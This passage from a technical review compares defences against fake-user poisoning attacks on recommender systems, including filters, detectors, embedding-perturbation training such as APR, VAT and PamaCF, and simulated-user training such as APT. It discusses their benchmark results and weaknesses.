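| LightGCN, Yelp2018 | 0.381 → 0.058 | 1.286 → 1.609 | 0.451 → 3.939 | 1.761 → 5.965 |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.234 → 0.118 | 0.639 → 0.334 | 0.231 → 0.585 | 0.718 → 1.304 |
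| Matrix factorisation, Yelp2018 | 0.035 → 0.015 | 0.073 → 0.181 | 0.223 → 0.376 | 0.153 → 0.331 |
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.148 → 0.200 | 0.120 → 0.165 | 0.201 → 0.292 | 0.246 → 0.355 |

With LightGCN on Yelp2018, the filter removes 85% of the random attack's effect, but it makes the DP attack almost nine times as successful and the Rev attack more than three times as successful. The number of users whose lists include the target falls from about 121 to 18 under the random attack, but rises from about 143 to 1,247 under the DP attack. The DP attack was only slightly stronger than the random attack before filtering, but 68 times as strong afterwards.

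Zhang and colleagues tested four defences in this setting, and the filter's rank among them changed just as sharply with the attack. StDenoise was the best against random fillers, just ahead of the 0.082% hit ratio left by VAT, which perturbs embeddings during training. A defender who tested only random fillers would therefore have chosen StDenoise, even though it was the worst of the four against each of the other three attacks. The Rev attack was more than six times as successful against StDenoise as against VAT.

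The filter strengthens both optimised attacks in all four rows of the table, by varying amounts. Its benefit against random fillers is less consistent. For matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the filter makes the random attack more successful too, and on Yelp2018 the reported spread around the filtered result, 0.038, is larger than the result itself.

The third dataset, MIND news, doesn't fit the pattern. With matrix factorisation, the filter cut the DP attack from 0.023% to 0.010% but slightly raised the random attack, from 0.032% to 0.036%. The DP attack hardly worked on MIND even without the filter, since 0.023% of its 141,920 users is about 33 people. Zhang and colleagues could not run the Rev attack on MIND because it ran out of memory.

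### Why removing odd interactions could help an attacker

Zhang and colleagues say the filter worked against the random attack because that attack chose items at random. They don't report which interactions the filter removed under the other attacks, so the following explanation of the increases is an inference.

An unpopular target has few real users, so most accounts that have interacted with it are fake. The filter's representation of the target is then close to a sum of the fake users' embeddings. If these users have similar profiles, each one's embedding resembles that sum, so the filter gives their interactions with the target high scores.

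Real people also have mixed tastes, and the filter flags some of their choices as odd. Deleting these choices leaves fake users with a larger share of the data. Suppose a filler item has 20 real users and 5 fake ones, so a fifth of its users are fake. If the filter deletes 8 of the real interactions and none of the fake ones, the fake share rises to 29%. When an item has fewer users, LightGCN gives each of them more weight in the item's embedding. The fake users would then have more influence on the filler item, and through it on the real users who still have that item in their history.

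Counting the real and fake interactions that the filter deletes under each attack would test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the filter damages the model in general. With matrix factorisation on clean Gowalla data, it lowered the hit ratio for real held-out interactions from 11.4% to 10.5%. But general damage wouldn't easily explain why the filter weakens the random attack and strengthens the DP attack with LightGCN on both Gowalla and Yelp2018.

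### A detector trained on random fake users

GraphRfi trains a fraud detector together with the recommender, so that suspicious users have less influence on the recommendations. Unlike StDenoise, it needs labelled fake users, which in this benchmark all came from the random attack. The table gives hit ratios in percent, before and after adding the defence.

| Victim model and data | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
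|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.234 → 0.099 | 0.639 → 0.710 | 0.231 → 0.228 | 0.718 → 0.564 |
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.148 → 0.159 | 0.120 → 0.154 | 0.201 → 0.174 | 0.246 → 0.206 |
| LightGCN, Yelp2018 | 0.381 → 0.434 | 1.286 → 0.958 | 0.451 → 0.581 | 1.761 → 1.597 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp2018 | 0.035 → 0.032 | 0.073 → 0.058 | 0.223 → 0.200 | 0.153 → 0.129 |

The results for LightGCN on Gowalla are what we would expect if the detector had learned to detect only one attack. GraphRfi reduces the effect of the random attack by 58% and of the Rev attack by 21%, but it has almost no effect on DP, and the bandwagon attack becomes 11% more effective.

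The pattern reverses with matrix factorisation on the same data, where GraphRfi reduces the DP and Rev attacks by 13% and 16% but does not reduce the random attack, even though it trained on examples of it. With LightGCN on Yelp2018, the random attack also becomes more successful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors defend well against attacks that match their training data and that GraphRfi does much worse against others. Their results support this clearly for LightGCN on Gowalla, but not for the other combinations in the table. Many of the changes are also smaller than the reported spread.

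*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, suggests a reason for GraphRfi's weakness against the DP attack. GraphRfi treats users as suspicious when the recommender predicts their behaviour badly. The DP attack takes its fillers from a poisoned recommender's predictions, so its fake users should be easy to predict. This explanation fits the result for LightGCN on Gowalla but not the improvement with matrix factorisation.

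Detectors also misclassify real users. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) reports results for the same four attacks and attributes a decline in recommendation quality to such mistakes by GraphRfi and LLM4Dec, a detector that uses a language model.

### Adding a language model's general knowledge

A detector trained only on random fake users might do better if it also had information about how people normally behave. LLM4Dec turns a user's history into text, with details such as each item's title and category, and prompts a language model to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. A small classifier, trained on labelled fake users, turns the model's output into a probability.

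In the *Shortest Plank* benchmark, LLM4Dec was also trained on random fake users, and Zhang and colleagues could test it only on MIND, where the items have descriptions. With LightGCN, it reduced the random attack and the new bandwagon attack by about 30% each. The DP attack stayed at 0.006%, but that is only eight or nine people, so there was little for a defence to reduce. With matrix factorisation, LLM4Dec reduced the random attack by 38%, the bandwagon attack by 51% and the DP attack by 17%.

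The *LoRec* paper tested language models more thoroughly, on sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the previous ones. The labelled fake users came from the bandwagon attack, and the random, DP and Rev attacks had no labelled examples.

LoRec, the paper's main method, combines the language model's output with information from the recommender, including its predictions of each user's next item. Each update lowers the training weight of users who look more suspicious than average and raises everyone else's, so a real user who is wrongly suspected can regain weight later. The table gives target hit ratios in percent on Amazon's video game data.

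| Defence | Bandwagon (seen in training) | Random (new) | DP (new) | Rev (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.889 | 0.458 | 0.858 |
| StDenoise | 1.106 | 0.633 | 0.334 | 1.132 |
| GraphRfi | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.506 | 0.950 |
| LLM4Dec | 0.235 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.432 |
| LoRec | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.080 |

GraphRfi barely reduced the bandwagon attack, even though it had trained on that attack, and both optimised attacks became more successful. LLM4Dec reduced all the attacks, but it cut bandwagon by 74% and DP by only 30%. LoRec did much better, cutting the new attacks by 78% to 92%. On MIND, it cut the DP attack by 96%, from 0.099% to 0.004%.

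The language model seems to be part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from LoRec, the defence weakened more against the DP attack than against the bandwagon attack. Increasing the language model's influence also helped against DP, while a little influence was enough against bandwagon.

However, these tests were easier than they look. Before any defence, the DP attack was weaker than random fillers on all three datasets, reaching 1.978% against 5.646% on Amazon's arts and crafts data, for example. Huang and colleagues had designed the attack for recommenders that ignore the order of items, so LoRec was not tested against an attack optimised for the kind of model it was protecting. LoRec also had labelled fake users equal in number to 10% of the real ones, ten times as many as in the attack. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend LoRec to ordinary collaborative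 filtering, partly because the labelled fake users could themselves distort the recommender.

### Training on six attacks instead of one

In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained their detector on a more varied set of six attacks: random, bandwagon, and four that use machine learning to design the fake users (GTA, PoisonRec, PipAttack and CLeaR). They ran each attack with popular, unpopular and randomly chosen targets on three datasets.

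SemanticShield first applies two fixed rules, which flag users who closely resemble another user or have an unusually large share of unpopular items. A small language model then classifies each flagged user as real or fake, based on the descriptions of that user's items. Li and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for labelling a real one as fake.

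SemanticShield caught between 96.67% and 100% of the fake users in two attacks held back from its training, GOAT and FedRecAttack, and wrongly flagged at most 0.51% of real users. It performed similarly on the six attacks used in training, where its lowest detection rate was 98.33%.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.51% matters when fake users are rare. Among 10,000 real users and 100 fake ones, the detector would flag about 51 real users and 97 fake ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be genuine. The detection rates may also come from small samples. On all three datasets they are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had about 60 fake users. A rate of 96.67% would then mean the detector missed two.

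The new attacks may not have been very different from the old ones. FedRecAttack, like PipAttack from the training set, targets federated recommenders, which train across many users' devices. Neither new attack was designed to evade SemanticShield. The detector treats every user who passes its first stage as real, so an attacker who knew that stage's two rules could try to build fake users that never reach the language model. Li and colleagues report how many fake users they caught but not how many real users still saw the target, so their results can't be compared directly with the hit ratios in the other tests.

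### Using how quickly the model learns fake users

*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no labelled fake users. In its pilot tests with LightGCN, the training loss of fake users fell faster than that of real ones, perhaps because the fake users resemble each other. Deleting the users with the lowest loss left some fake users in place, and the target still appeared in recommendations. Deleting more users lowered recommendation performance by up to 41%.

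Trust-GRS therefore uses the lowest-loss users only as a starting point:

1. Train the recommender for a few rounds and take the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss, most of whom should be fake.
2. Score the items these users have in common with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. Items that many of them share are probably the targets.
3. Give every user in the full dataset a suspicion score based on the scores of their items.
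4. Train the recommender again, with less weight on suspicious users and items.

Mu and colleagues tested this defence against twelve attacks, including the DP attack but not the random or bandwagon attacks. Fake users made up 5% of the data, five times the share in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The defence reduced the target hit ratio to zero for every attack on all three datasets. AntiFU, an earlier defence that trains on a predefined set of attacks, was far less consistent. Against the AUSH attack, it reduced the hit ratio to zero on MovieLens but had no effect on Epinions, a dataset of product reviews.

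Trust-GRS trains on no labelled attacks, but the idea behind it came from a pattern in the training loss for nine of the twelve attacks. Mu and colleagues show the same pattern for a tenth, CLeaR, so only the DP and Bi-B attacks are new. Trust-GRS reduced both to zero, from about 0.2% for DP and between 0.23% and 1.08% for Bi-B.

The result against Bi-B depended on a threshold for deciding which items count as fake. On MovieLens, Bi-B still reached 0.12% and CLeaR 0.22% with no threshold, but a threshold of 0.6 brought both to zero. Mu and colleagues explain that stronger attacks produce fake users who look more like real ones, so more real users end up in the starting group. Lowering the threshold catches more fake items but also misclassifies real ones, and for CLeaR this reduced recommendation quality by up to 31%. A defender without labelled attacks can't easily tell which threshold is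 low enough.

The method also depends on fake users being easy to learn and sharing the same targets. Mu and colleagues found that the loss on fake users falls faster when there are more of them, so the signal may be weaker at a budget of 1%. They also suggest that future attacks could smooth out the differences between real and fake users.

### One detector, three sets of results

Results for Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a 2015 detector that traces suspicious behaviour from user to user, varied widely with the dataset and the attack. Li, Zhou and colleagues include it under the name CBS. On MovieLens, it caught 93% to 97% of the fake users from all six attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.59%. On Amazon clothing data, it caught 95% of the fake users with random fillers but only 27% of those from PoisonRec.

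In Mu and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, FAP hardly reduced any attack. It lowered CLeaR's hit ratio only from 0.29% to 0.26%, although Li and colleagues had found that FAP caught 95% of CLeaR's fake users on the same dataset. The two groups used different budgets, 5% and 1%, but neither tested whether that explains the gap.

*AlignPoison* (2026) used FAP to test an attack on generative recommenders, which produce recommendations much as a language model produces text. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real users, FAP caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would have caught. A second detector, which measures how far a user's history lies from real ones in the recommender's internal representations, separated these fake users from real ones less well than it separated bandwagon users.

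## Training that perturbs embeddings

Adversarial training in recommenders usually means perturbing the embeddings during training. It doesn't try to tell fake users from real ones, so it needs no labelled fake users. It can't overfit to random filler items the way a detector can, but its results still vary a lot from attack to attack.

### The min-max loss in APR

*Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He et al., 2018) introduced the best-known method, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). The idea came from image recognition, where tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. A recommender's inputs are user and item IDs, and changing an ID gives a different user or item rather than a slightly altered one, so APR perturbs the embeddings instead.

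APR builds on the BPR loss, which compares two items for the same user. Suppose user $u$ has chosen item $i$ but not item $j$. The margin $m = p_u^{\top}(q_i - q_j)$ is how far $i$ outscores $j$, and the loss for this pair is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Write $\Theta$ for all the embeddings together. APR adds a second copy of the loss, calculated after a perturbation $\Delta$:

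$$\min_\Theta\left[\mathcal L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)\right]$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$. The outer minimization trains the embeddings to rank items well both with and without that perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the perturbed loss. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is intractable, so APR takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

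With matrix factorisation, this step has a simple form. The chosen item's embedding moves away from the user's, the unchosen item's moves towards it, and the user's embedding shifts away from the chosen item and towards the unchosen one. Each of the three moves by $\epsilon$. If $d = q_i - q_j$ and $\theta$ is the angle between $p_u$ and $d$, the margin becomes

$$m' = m-\epsilon\left(\lVert d\rVert+2\lVert p_u\rVert\right)+2\epsilon^2\cos\theta$$

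Suppose $p_u$ and $d$ both have length 2 and are 60 degrees apart, so the margin is 2. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the value that worked best for He and colleagues, the margin drops to −0.75 and the unchosen item ranks above the chosen one. The bound applies to each embedding separately, so every user and item embedding can move by up to 0.5 at once.

He and colleagues first measured how sensitive an ordinary model is to such changes, using NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit to hits near the top. On Gowalla, random perturbations of length 0.4 lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while adversarial perturbations of the same length lowered it by 21.2%. The team then compared models trained with and without APR. At a length of 0.5, adversarial perturbations lowered NDCG on Gowalla by 26.3% for the ordinary model and 2.9% for the APR model. At a length of 2, the losses were 78.0% and 29.2%.

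These experiments contained no fake users. The perturbations test whether small changes in the embeddings, which might occur when new users join and the model updates, can cause large changes in the recommendations. They don't represent an attacker who edits the model, as Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*. Anelli and colleagues also found that several smaller steps do more damage than APR's single step, even when the total size of the perturbation is the same.

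### What the bound leaves out

Fake users also change the embeddings, so APR might be expected to help against poisoning. But the changes APR applies in training differ from those an attacker causes.

One difference is that poisoning can move an embedding more than $\epsilon$ from where it would otherwise have been. In the two-dimensional example of the influential-user attack, one well-aimed fake user moved the target's embedding from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.5, 2.5)$, a distance of 2.5.

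The fake users in an attack are also coordinated in a way that APR's perturbations are not. APR computes changes that make the ranking worse in general, and it recalculates them for each batch of training data. An attacker's fake users all pull a few items in directions chosen to change those items' ranking. The model's overall accuracy may hardly change.

APR counteracts the attack when it trains on real users who haven't used the target item, because it moves the target towards each of them and trains the model to keep ranking it below the items they have used. But APR also trains on the fake users' data. Fake users have chosen the target, so APR moves it away from them and trains the model to rank it highly anyway, which reinforces the attack.

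The reinforcement can be large. The weight on a pair's update is $1-\sigma(m)$, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. In the example above, the perturbation lowers the margin from 2 to −0.75, which raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.68. If that pair belonged to a fake user, its update would have almost six times as much weight in the perturbed loss as in the ordinary loss.

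Pairs in which fake users choose the target may also outnumber pairs in which the target is the unchosen item. If all of the roughly 300 fake users in the Gowalla tests by Zhang and colleagues rate the target, it appears as the chosen item about 300 times in each pass through the data. Training usually draws one unchosen item at random for each interaction, so each of the 40,981 items would appear as the unchosen one about 20 times. Protection against bounded perturbations therefore needn't mean protection against fake users, although this calculation doesn't show that APR strengthens attacks overall, since each pair's effect depends on its margin.

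Two papers on rival defences make a similar criticism. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) argues that small parameter perturbations "do not comply with the poisoning mechanism" and perform poorly with models that learn existing data very well. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* describes adversarial training as aimed at evasion attacks, which alter the input to an already trained model.

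### VAT and the users a model fits well

APR uses the same $\epsilon$ for every user, although most real users never see the target even when an attack succeeds. A large $\epsilon$ may worsen recommendations for users who were never at risk, while a small one may not protect the rest. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang et al.) proposes vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), which adjusts the perturbation for each user.

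To find out which users are at risk, Zhang and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and LightGCN on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 passes. Every 30 passes, they checked which users had a target item among their top fifty recommendations. Most users never had one, and almost no users had one at all ten checks. Most users who were affected at any check moved in and out of the affected group several times. Vulnerability therefore isn't a fixed trait that a defender could identify before training.

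Zhang and colleagues then grouped users by training loss, which is low when the model fits a user's history closely. In their LightGCN results, users with lower losses were more likely to be affected. They explain that an attack creates a false link between real users' histories and the target, and that a model has to fit a user's history well to pick up this link. In one example, the cosine similarity between the user's embedding and the target's was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

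A recommender is useful because it learns subtle links between what people have chosen and what they might want next, and a fake user's history adds links of the same kind. Fitting every user's history less closely would reduce the influence of fake users, but it would also discard real preferences.

However, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern using only the random and bandwagon attacks. Optimised attacks could reach different users, particularly if the attacker chooses which users to target. The result is also a correlation. For instance, users with common tastes might be both easy for the model to fit and easy to reach with popular filler items, without one causing the other.

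VAT limits the perturbation for user $u$ to $\rho\,g(\mathcal L_u)$, where $\rho$ is a maximum shared by all users and $\mathcal L_u$ is the user's training loss. With $\bar{\mathcal L}$ for the average loss, the paper defines the vulnerability function as

$$g(\mathcal L_u)=\sigma\left(\left(\frac{\mathcal L_u-\bar{\mathcal L}}{\bar{\mathcal L}}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

VAT is meant to give well-fitted users larger perturbations, but the formula as printed gives them smaller ones. A user with half the average loss gets $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, and a user with one and a half times the average gets $\sigma(2)=0.88$. A minus sign would correct the order, but $g$ would still jump from almost 1 to almost 0 as a user's loss rose past the average. VAT's results may come from a different version of the rule than the one the paper describes.

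Mu and colleagues found that loss falls faster on fake users than on real ones. If VAT works as intended, it would therefore give fake users large perturbations too. Zhang and colleagues don't report what effect this has.

### PamaCF and the size of an embedding

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, from the same research group, proposes a second way to vary the perturbation. Its method, PamaCF, gives larger perturbations to users with longer embeddings. A step of length 0.5 changes the direction of a short embedding much more than that of a long one. He et al. had already noticed that embeddings grow during APR training, which reduces the relative effect of a fixed perturbation.

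The argument for PamaCF comes from a simplified model, the Gaussian recommender system, which has only one item. Each user rates it $r=+1$ or $r=-1$. The user's embedding $p_u$ starts as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on $r\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is a fixed vector, and the item's embedding $q$ starts as the average of $r\,p_u$ over all users. The model predicts that a user likes the item if the inner product of the two embeddings is positive. A user's error is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

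With step size $\gamma$, ordinary training updates a user's embedding to $p_u+\gamma r q$. Adversarial training updates it to

$$\left(1-\frac{\gamma\lambda\epsilon}{\lVert p_u\rVert}\right)p_u+\gamma(1+\lambda)\,r q$$

The first theorem states that, after a period of ordinary training, the error is lower if the next pass uses adversarial training than if it uses ordinary training. The second theorem extends this to data with fake users. Both require $\epsilon < \min(\|p_u\|, \|\bar p\|)/(\gamma\lambda)$ and require $\bar p$ to be long compared with the random spread of the users' embeddings. Two further theorems give upper and lower bounds on how much the error falls in each pass of adversarial training. Both bounds rise with $\epsilon$ within the permitted range.

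Much of the advantage in the first theorem doesn't depend on the perturbation. Even with $\epsilon=0$, adversarial training multiplies the step towards the correct rating by $1+\lambda$, because it counts the loss twice. With $\gamma=0.01$, $\lambda=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and an embedding of length 1, this doubles the step, while the perturbation shrinks the old embedding by only 0.5%. Ordinary training with a larger step size would give most of the same benefit.

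The theorems also allow much larger values of $\epsilon$ than are usable in practice. With these numbers, and $\bar p$ also of length 1, they allow any $\epsilon$ below 100, but He and colleagues found that recommendation quality dropped sharply when $\epsilon$ went much above 1.

The theorems cover coordinated fake users as well as random ones, because the attacker inserts their embeddings directly and can choose any values no larger than $\alpha$ in size. But every real user in the model has already rated the item, and training uses that rating. The error measures whether the system can reproduce ratings it has seen, while a promotion attack works on people who have never rated the target item. The theorems also compare adversarial training only with ordinary training on the same poisoned data, so they don't guarantee a small error. The paper lists its reliance on the Gaussian model as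 a limitation.

PamaCF takes from this analysis the idea that users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger perturbations. It limits the perturbation for each user to

$$\rho\,\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert p_u\rVert-\overline{\lVert p\rVert}}{\overline{\lVert p\rVert}}\right)$$

where $\overline{\lVert p\rVert}$ is the average length of the users' embeddings. A user of average length gets half of $\rho$, a user with twice the average length gets 73% of it, and a user whose embedding is close to zero gets 27%.

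### Results against four attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested APR and VAT in the same benchmark as the StDenoise filter and the GraphRfi detector. The PamaCF paper used the same attacks and budget. The table gives target hit ratios as percentages. PamaCF has no results for LightGCN on Yelp2018.

| Victim model and data | Training | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | Ordinary | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
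| | APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| | VAT | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 |
| | PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | Ordinary | 0.234 | 0.639 | 0.231 | 0.718 |
| | APR | 0.090 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.655 |
| | VAT | 0.089 | 0.259 | 0.141 | 0.456 |
| | PamaCF | 0.053 | 0.194 | 0.116 | 0.336 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp2018 | Ordinary | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
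| | APR | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| | VAT | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.142 | 0.090 |
| | PamaCF | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| LightGCN, Yelp2018 | Ordinary | 0.381 | 1.286 | 0.451 | 1.761 |
| | APR | 0.291 | 1.052 | 0.370 | 1.139 |
| | VAT | 0.082 | 0.694 | 0.365 | 0.927 |

With LightGCN on Yelp2018, VAT's success against random fillers overstates how well it works in general. It cuts the effect of the random attack by 78%, the Rev attack by 47% and the DP attack by only 19%. The average target still reaches about 294 users under Rev and 116 under DP, compared with 26 under the random attack. With LightGCN on Gowalla and matrix factorisation on Yelp2018, VAT also reduces the random attack more than either optimised attack.

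With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the order reverses. VAT cuts the DP attack by 86% and the Rev attack by 58%, but the random attack by only 18%, which is within the reported spread. APR cuts the DP attack from 0.201% to 0.034%, while the random attack rises from 0.148% to 0.201% and the Rev attack from 0.246% to 0.261%. Those two increases are small compared with the spread, so the safest conclusion is that APR didn't help against either attack. A defender who tested only the random attack would have rejected APR and missed its large effect on DP.

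APR's result on the MIND news data is harder to attribute to chance. With matrix factorisation, APR increased the random attack's success rate from 0.032% to 0.083% (about 45 users to 118), with a spread of 0.013 or less. It still reduced the success rate of the bandwagon attack from 0.169% to 0.068% and that of the DP attack from 0.023% to 0.008%.

APR fails in the opposite way on NeurMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. On Gowalla, the PamaCF paper reports that APR cut the random attack from 0.404% to 0.094%, but barely changed the DP attack, from 0.047% to 0.046%, and roughly doubled the Rev attack, from 0.210% to 0.426%. This is the clearest case in which APR looks strong against random fillers but makes an optimised attack more effective.

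Neither paper explains why APR's effect varies so much. It may vary because the balance between protecting real users and reinforcing fake ones depends on the model and the attack. Measuring how much real and fake users each move the target during APR training would test this.

VAT and PamaCF are more consistent. VAT lowered the hit ratio in all 22 comparisons across Gowalla, Yelp2018 and MIND, and PamaCF lowered it in all 19 of its comparisons, though some of these reductions were within the spread. Varying the perturbation by user seems to avoid APR's worst results. Against Rev with NeurMF, however, PamaCF lowered the hit ratio only from 0.210% to 0.186%.

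None of these four attacks takes the defence into account. Zhang and colleagues separately tried a DP attack adapted to VAT. A newer attack in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) still did better than older ones against PamaCF.

### The effect on ordinary recommendations

Adversarial training usually makes recommenders more accurate, although it often makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. He and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model on Yelp data until it had almost stopped improving, then continued with adversarial personalised ranking (APR). The share of real held-out interactions that appeared in the top hundred recommendations rose from 17.2% to 18.8%, while continuing with ordinary training instead added little. The gains were smaller for models with short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit, so APR seems to work partly by reducing overfitting.

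The later methods improve accuracy further. With matrix factorisation on clean Gowalla data, the top-twenty hit ratio for real held-out interactions was 11.4% with ordinary training, 13.1% with APR, 13.4% with VAT and 13.5% with PamaCF. On Yelp2018, the ratios were 3.8%, 4.1%, 4.1% and 4.2%, in the same order. These gains give defenders a reason to use the methods even without an attack.

But a method can improve recommendations without improving protection. SharpCF, a variant of APR from *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023), raised the same measure on Gowalla to 13.2%, slightly more than APR did. With SharpCF, all four attacks became 38% to 51% more successful in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On Yelp2018, SharpCF also improved the recommendations but left the attacks almost unchanged.

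APR can also change which items people see, which average accuracy does not measure. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) compared APR with ordinary BPR training. On Amazon data, APR improved recall by 2.6%, but the average popularity of recommended items rose by 23%. The share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's top fifty fell from 99% to 91%, and the share of recommendations that went to items outside the most popular fifth fell from 35% to 28%. On MovieLens-100K, these measures hardly changed.

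BPR trains on pairs of items, one that the user chose and one that the user didn't. The chosen items are often popular, because popular items have more interactions, while the unchosen items are sampled evenly from the whole catalogue. Training therefore pushes popular items up more often than down. In ordinary training, this effect fades as the model learns to rank the pairs correctly, but APR's perturbations keep the updates large, so the effect continues.

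Favouring popular items could also make APR look more protective than it is. The main attack tests use unpopular targets, which a model that favours popular items will recommend less often whether or not it resists fake users. Zhang and colleagues found that VAT also outperformed the other defences when attackers on Gowalla promoted popular items, so popularity probably doesn't explain all of VAT's advantage. They don't report how popular the recommended items were, so it's unclear how much of the protection comes from favouring popular items.

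## Training that adds simulated users

Perturbing embeddings only imitates the effect of fake users. A defender can also simulate the fake users and train on them. In the image recognition equivalent, the defender knows what the model should learn, because a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat. But a fake user's profile has no correct version, so the defender has to decide what the model should do with it.

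### Training on fakes from a known attack

A defender can label the simulated users as fake and train a detector on them. Entezari and Papalexakis did this in *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, using Tang and colleagues' unrolled attack on the Gowalla check-in data. They trained an SVM on 131 fake users and about 13,100 real ones, and it caught roughly 85% of the fakes in cross-validation. Removing the flagged accounts lowered the target hit ratio from 14.15% to 10.95%, close to the 10.21% measured without an attack.

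The fakes used for training and testing came from the same attack, so the results don't show how well the detector would handle fakes from a different one. Entezari and Papalexakis say that a defender would need example fakes for every kind of attack, which isn't always feasible because some attacks are unknown. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, adds that the fakes researchers inject may not resemble the ones real attackers use.

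Entezari and Papalexakis also tried a defence that needs no examples. It cuts the table of ratings into patches and rebuilds each patch from its main patterns, which should discard the faint traces of a few fake users. With one patch size, the target hit ratio fell to 10.91%, about the same as with the detector. However, they chose settings that had worked against this attack, and a defender would have to choose them beforehand.

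The other option is to put the simulated users into the recommender's own training data. Zhang and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, much like APR's:

$$\min_\Theta\ \max_{D'}\ \left[\mathcal L(D\,|\,\Theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(D\cup D'\,|\,\Theta)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the collected data, $D'$ is a limited number of simulated users, $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ weights the second loss. The inner step searches for the users that the model fits worst, and the outer step trains the model to fit them.

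Taken literally, this simulates the wrong attacker, because a promotion attack doesn't need to raise the model's overall loss. In Entezari and Papalexakis's test, the attack raised the target hit ratio by more than a third, while the hit ratio for real held-out interactions only fell from 75.9% to 75.8%. A model fits users worst when their items have little in common, which is also true of users with random fillers. Training on these users might therefore prepare a model for random-filler attacks but do little against optimised ones. Zhang and colleagues also point out that adding users doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of fakes already in the data.

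### APT adds users that lower the loss

*Fight Fire with Fire* reversed the inner step in 2021. Its method, Adversarial Poisoning Training (APT), adds simulated users that make the data easier to fit. Their purpose is to minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training data, so the paper calls them ERM users. With $n$ of them, the objective is

$$\min_\Theta\ \min_{|D_{\text{ERM}}|=n}\ \mathcal L(D\cup D_{\text{ERM}}\,|\,\Theta)$$

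Both steps now lower the same loss, so this is a min-min problem. In outline, the defender:

1. starts with all the collected data, including any fake users;
2. uses influence functions to estimate how each possible simulated user would change the empirical risk, without retraining the model each time;
3. builds $n$ users that should lower it;
4. trains the recommender on the collected data and the ERM users together.

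The real attacker's accounts stay in the data, and the ERM users are meant to counterbalance them. The defender doesn't need labelled fake profiles, and doesn't have to know which items the attacker is promoting or how the attacker chose the filler items.

APT depends on the real data outweighing the fake data, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model predicts one rating for a film by minimising squared error. Ten real users gave the film 2 stars and one fake user gave it 5, so the best prediction is 2.27. If the defender adds ten users who must give whole stars, the error is lowest when they all give 2. The prediction then falls to 2.14, closer to the real users' rating.

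With three fake users instead of one, the best prediction starts at 2.69. The ten added users now fit best if they give 3 stars, which raises the prediction to 2.83, so the rule that weakened the smaller attack strengthens this one. Fake users can easily outnumber the real people who have rated an unpopular target item, as they did in Fang and colleagues' tests on Amazon music.

The example shows that the objective rewards agreement with the existing data. If the fake profiles already fit the model well, lowering the loss need not counteract them. Optimised fakes can fit this well, and those of the DP attack probably do, since their fillers come from a recommender's own predictions. The example doesn't predict how APT will perform, however, because a real recommender makes different predictions for different users, and ERM users may not rate the target at all.

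Added users also can't lower the loss on the collected data if training has already found the parameters that minimise it. ERM users can still help if training stopped early or if the penalty on large embeddings prevented a closer fit. Otherwise they lower the average loss only because they are easy to fit themselves, which doesn't protect anyone.

#### What the original experiments covered

*Fight Fire with Fire* tested APT against five poisoning attacks on four datasets. It reports that APT improved robustness significantly more than the other defences and made recommendations more accurate in most cases. The overall result combines the five attacks, so it doesn't show whether APT worked as well against optimised fillers as against random ones.

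The paper also proves that APT can raise an upper bound on robustness, which allows for a more robust model but doesn't guarantee one.

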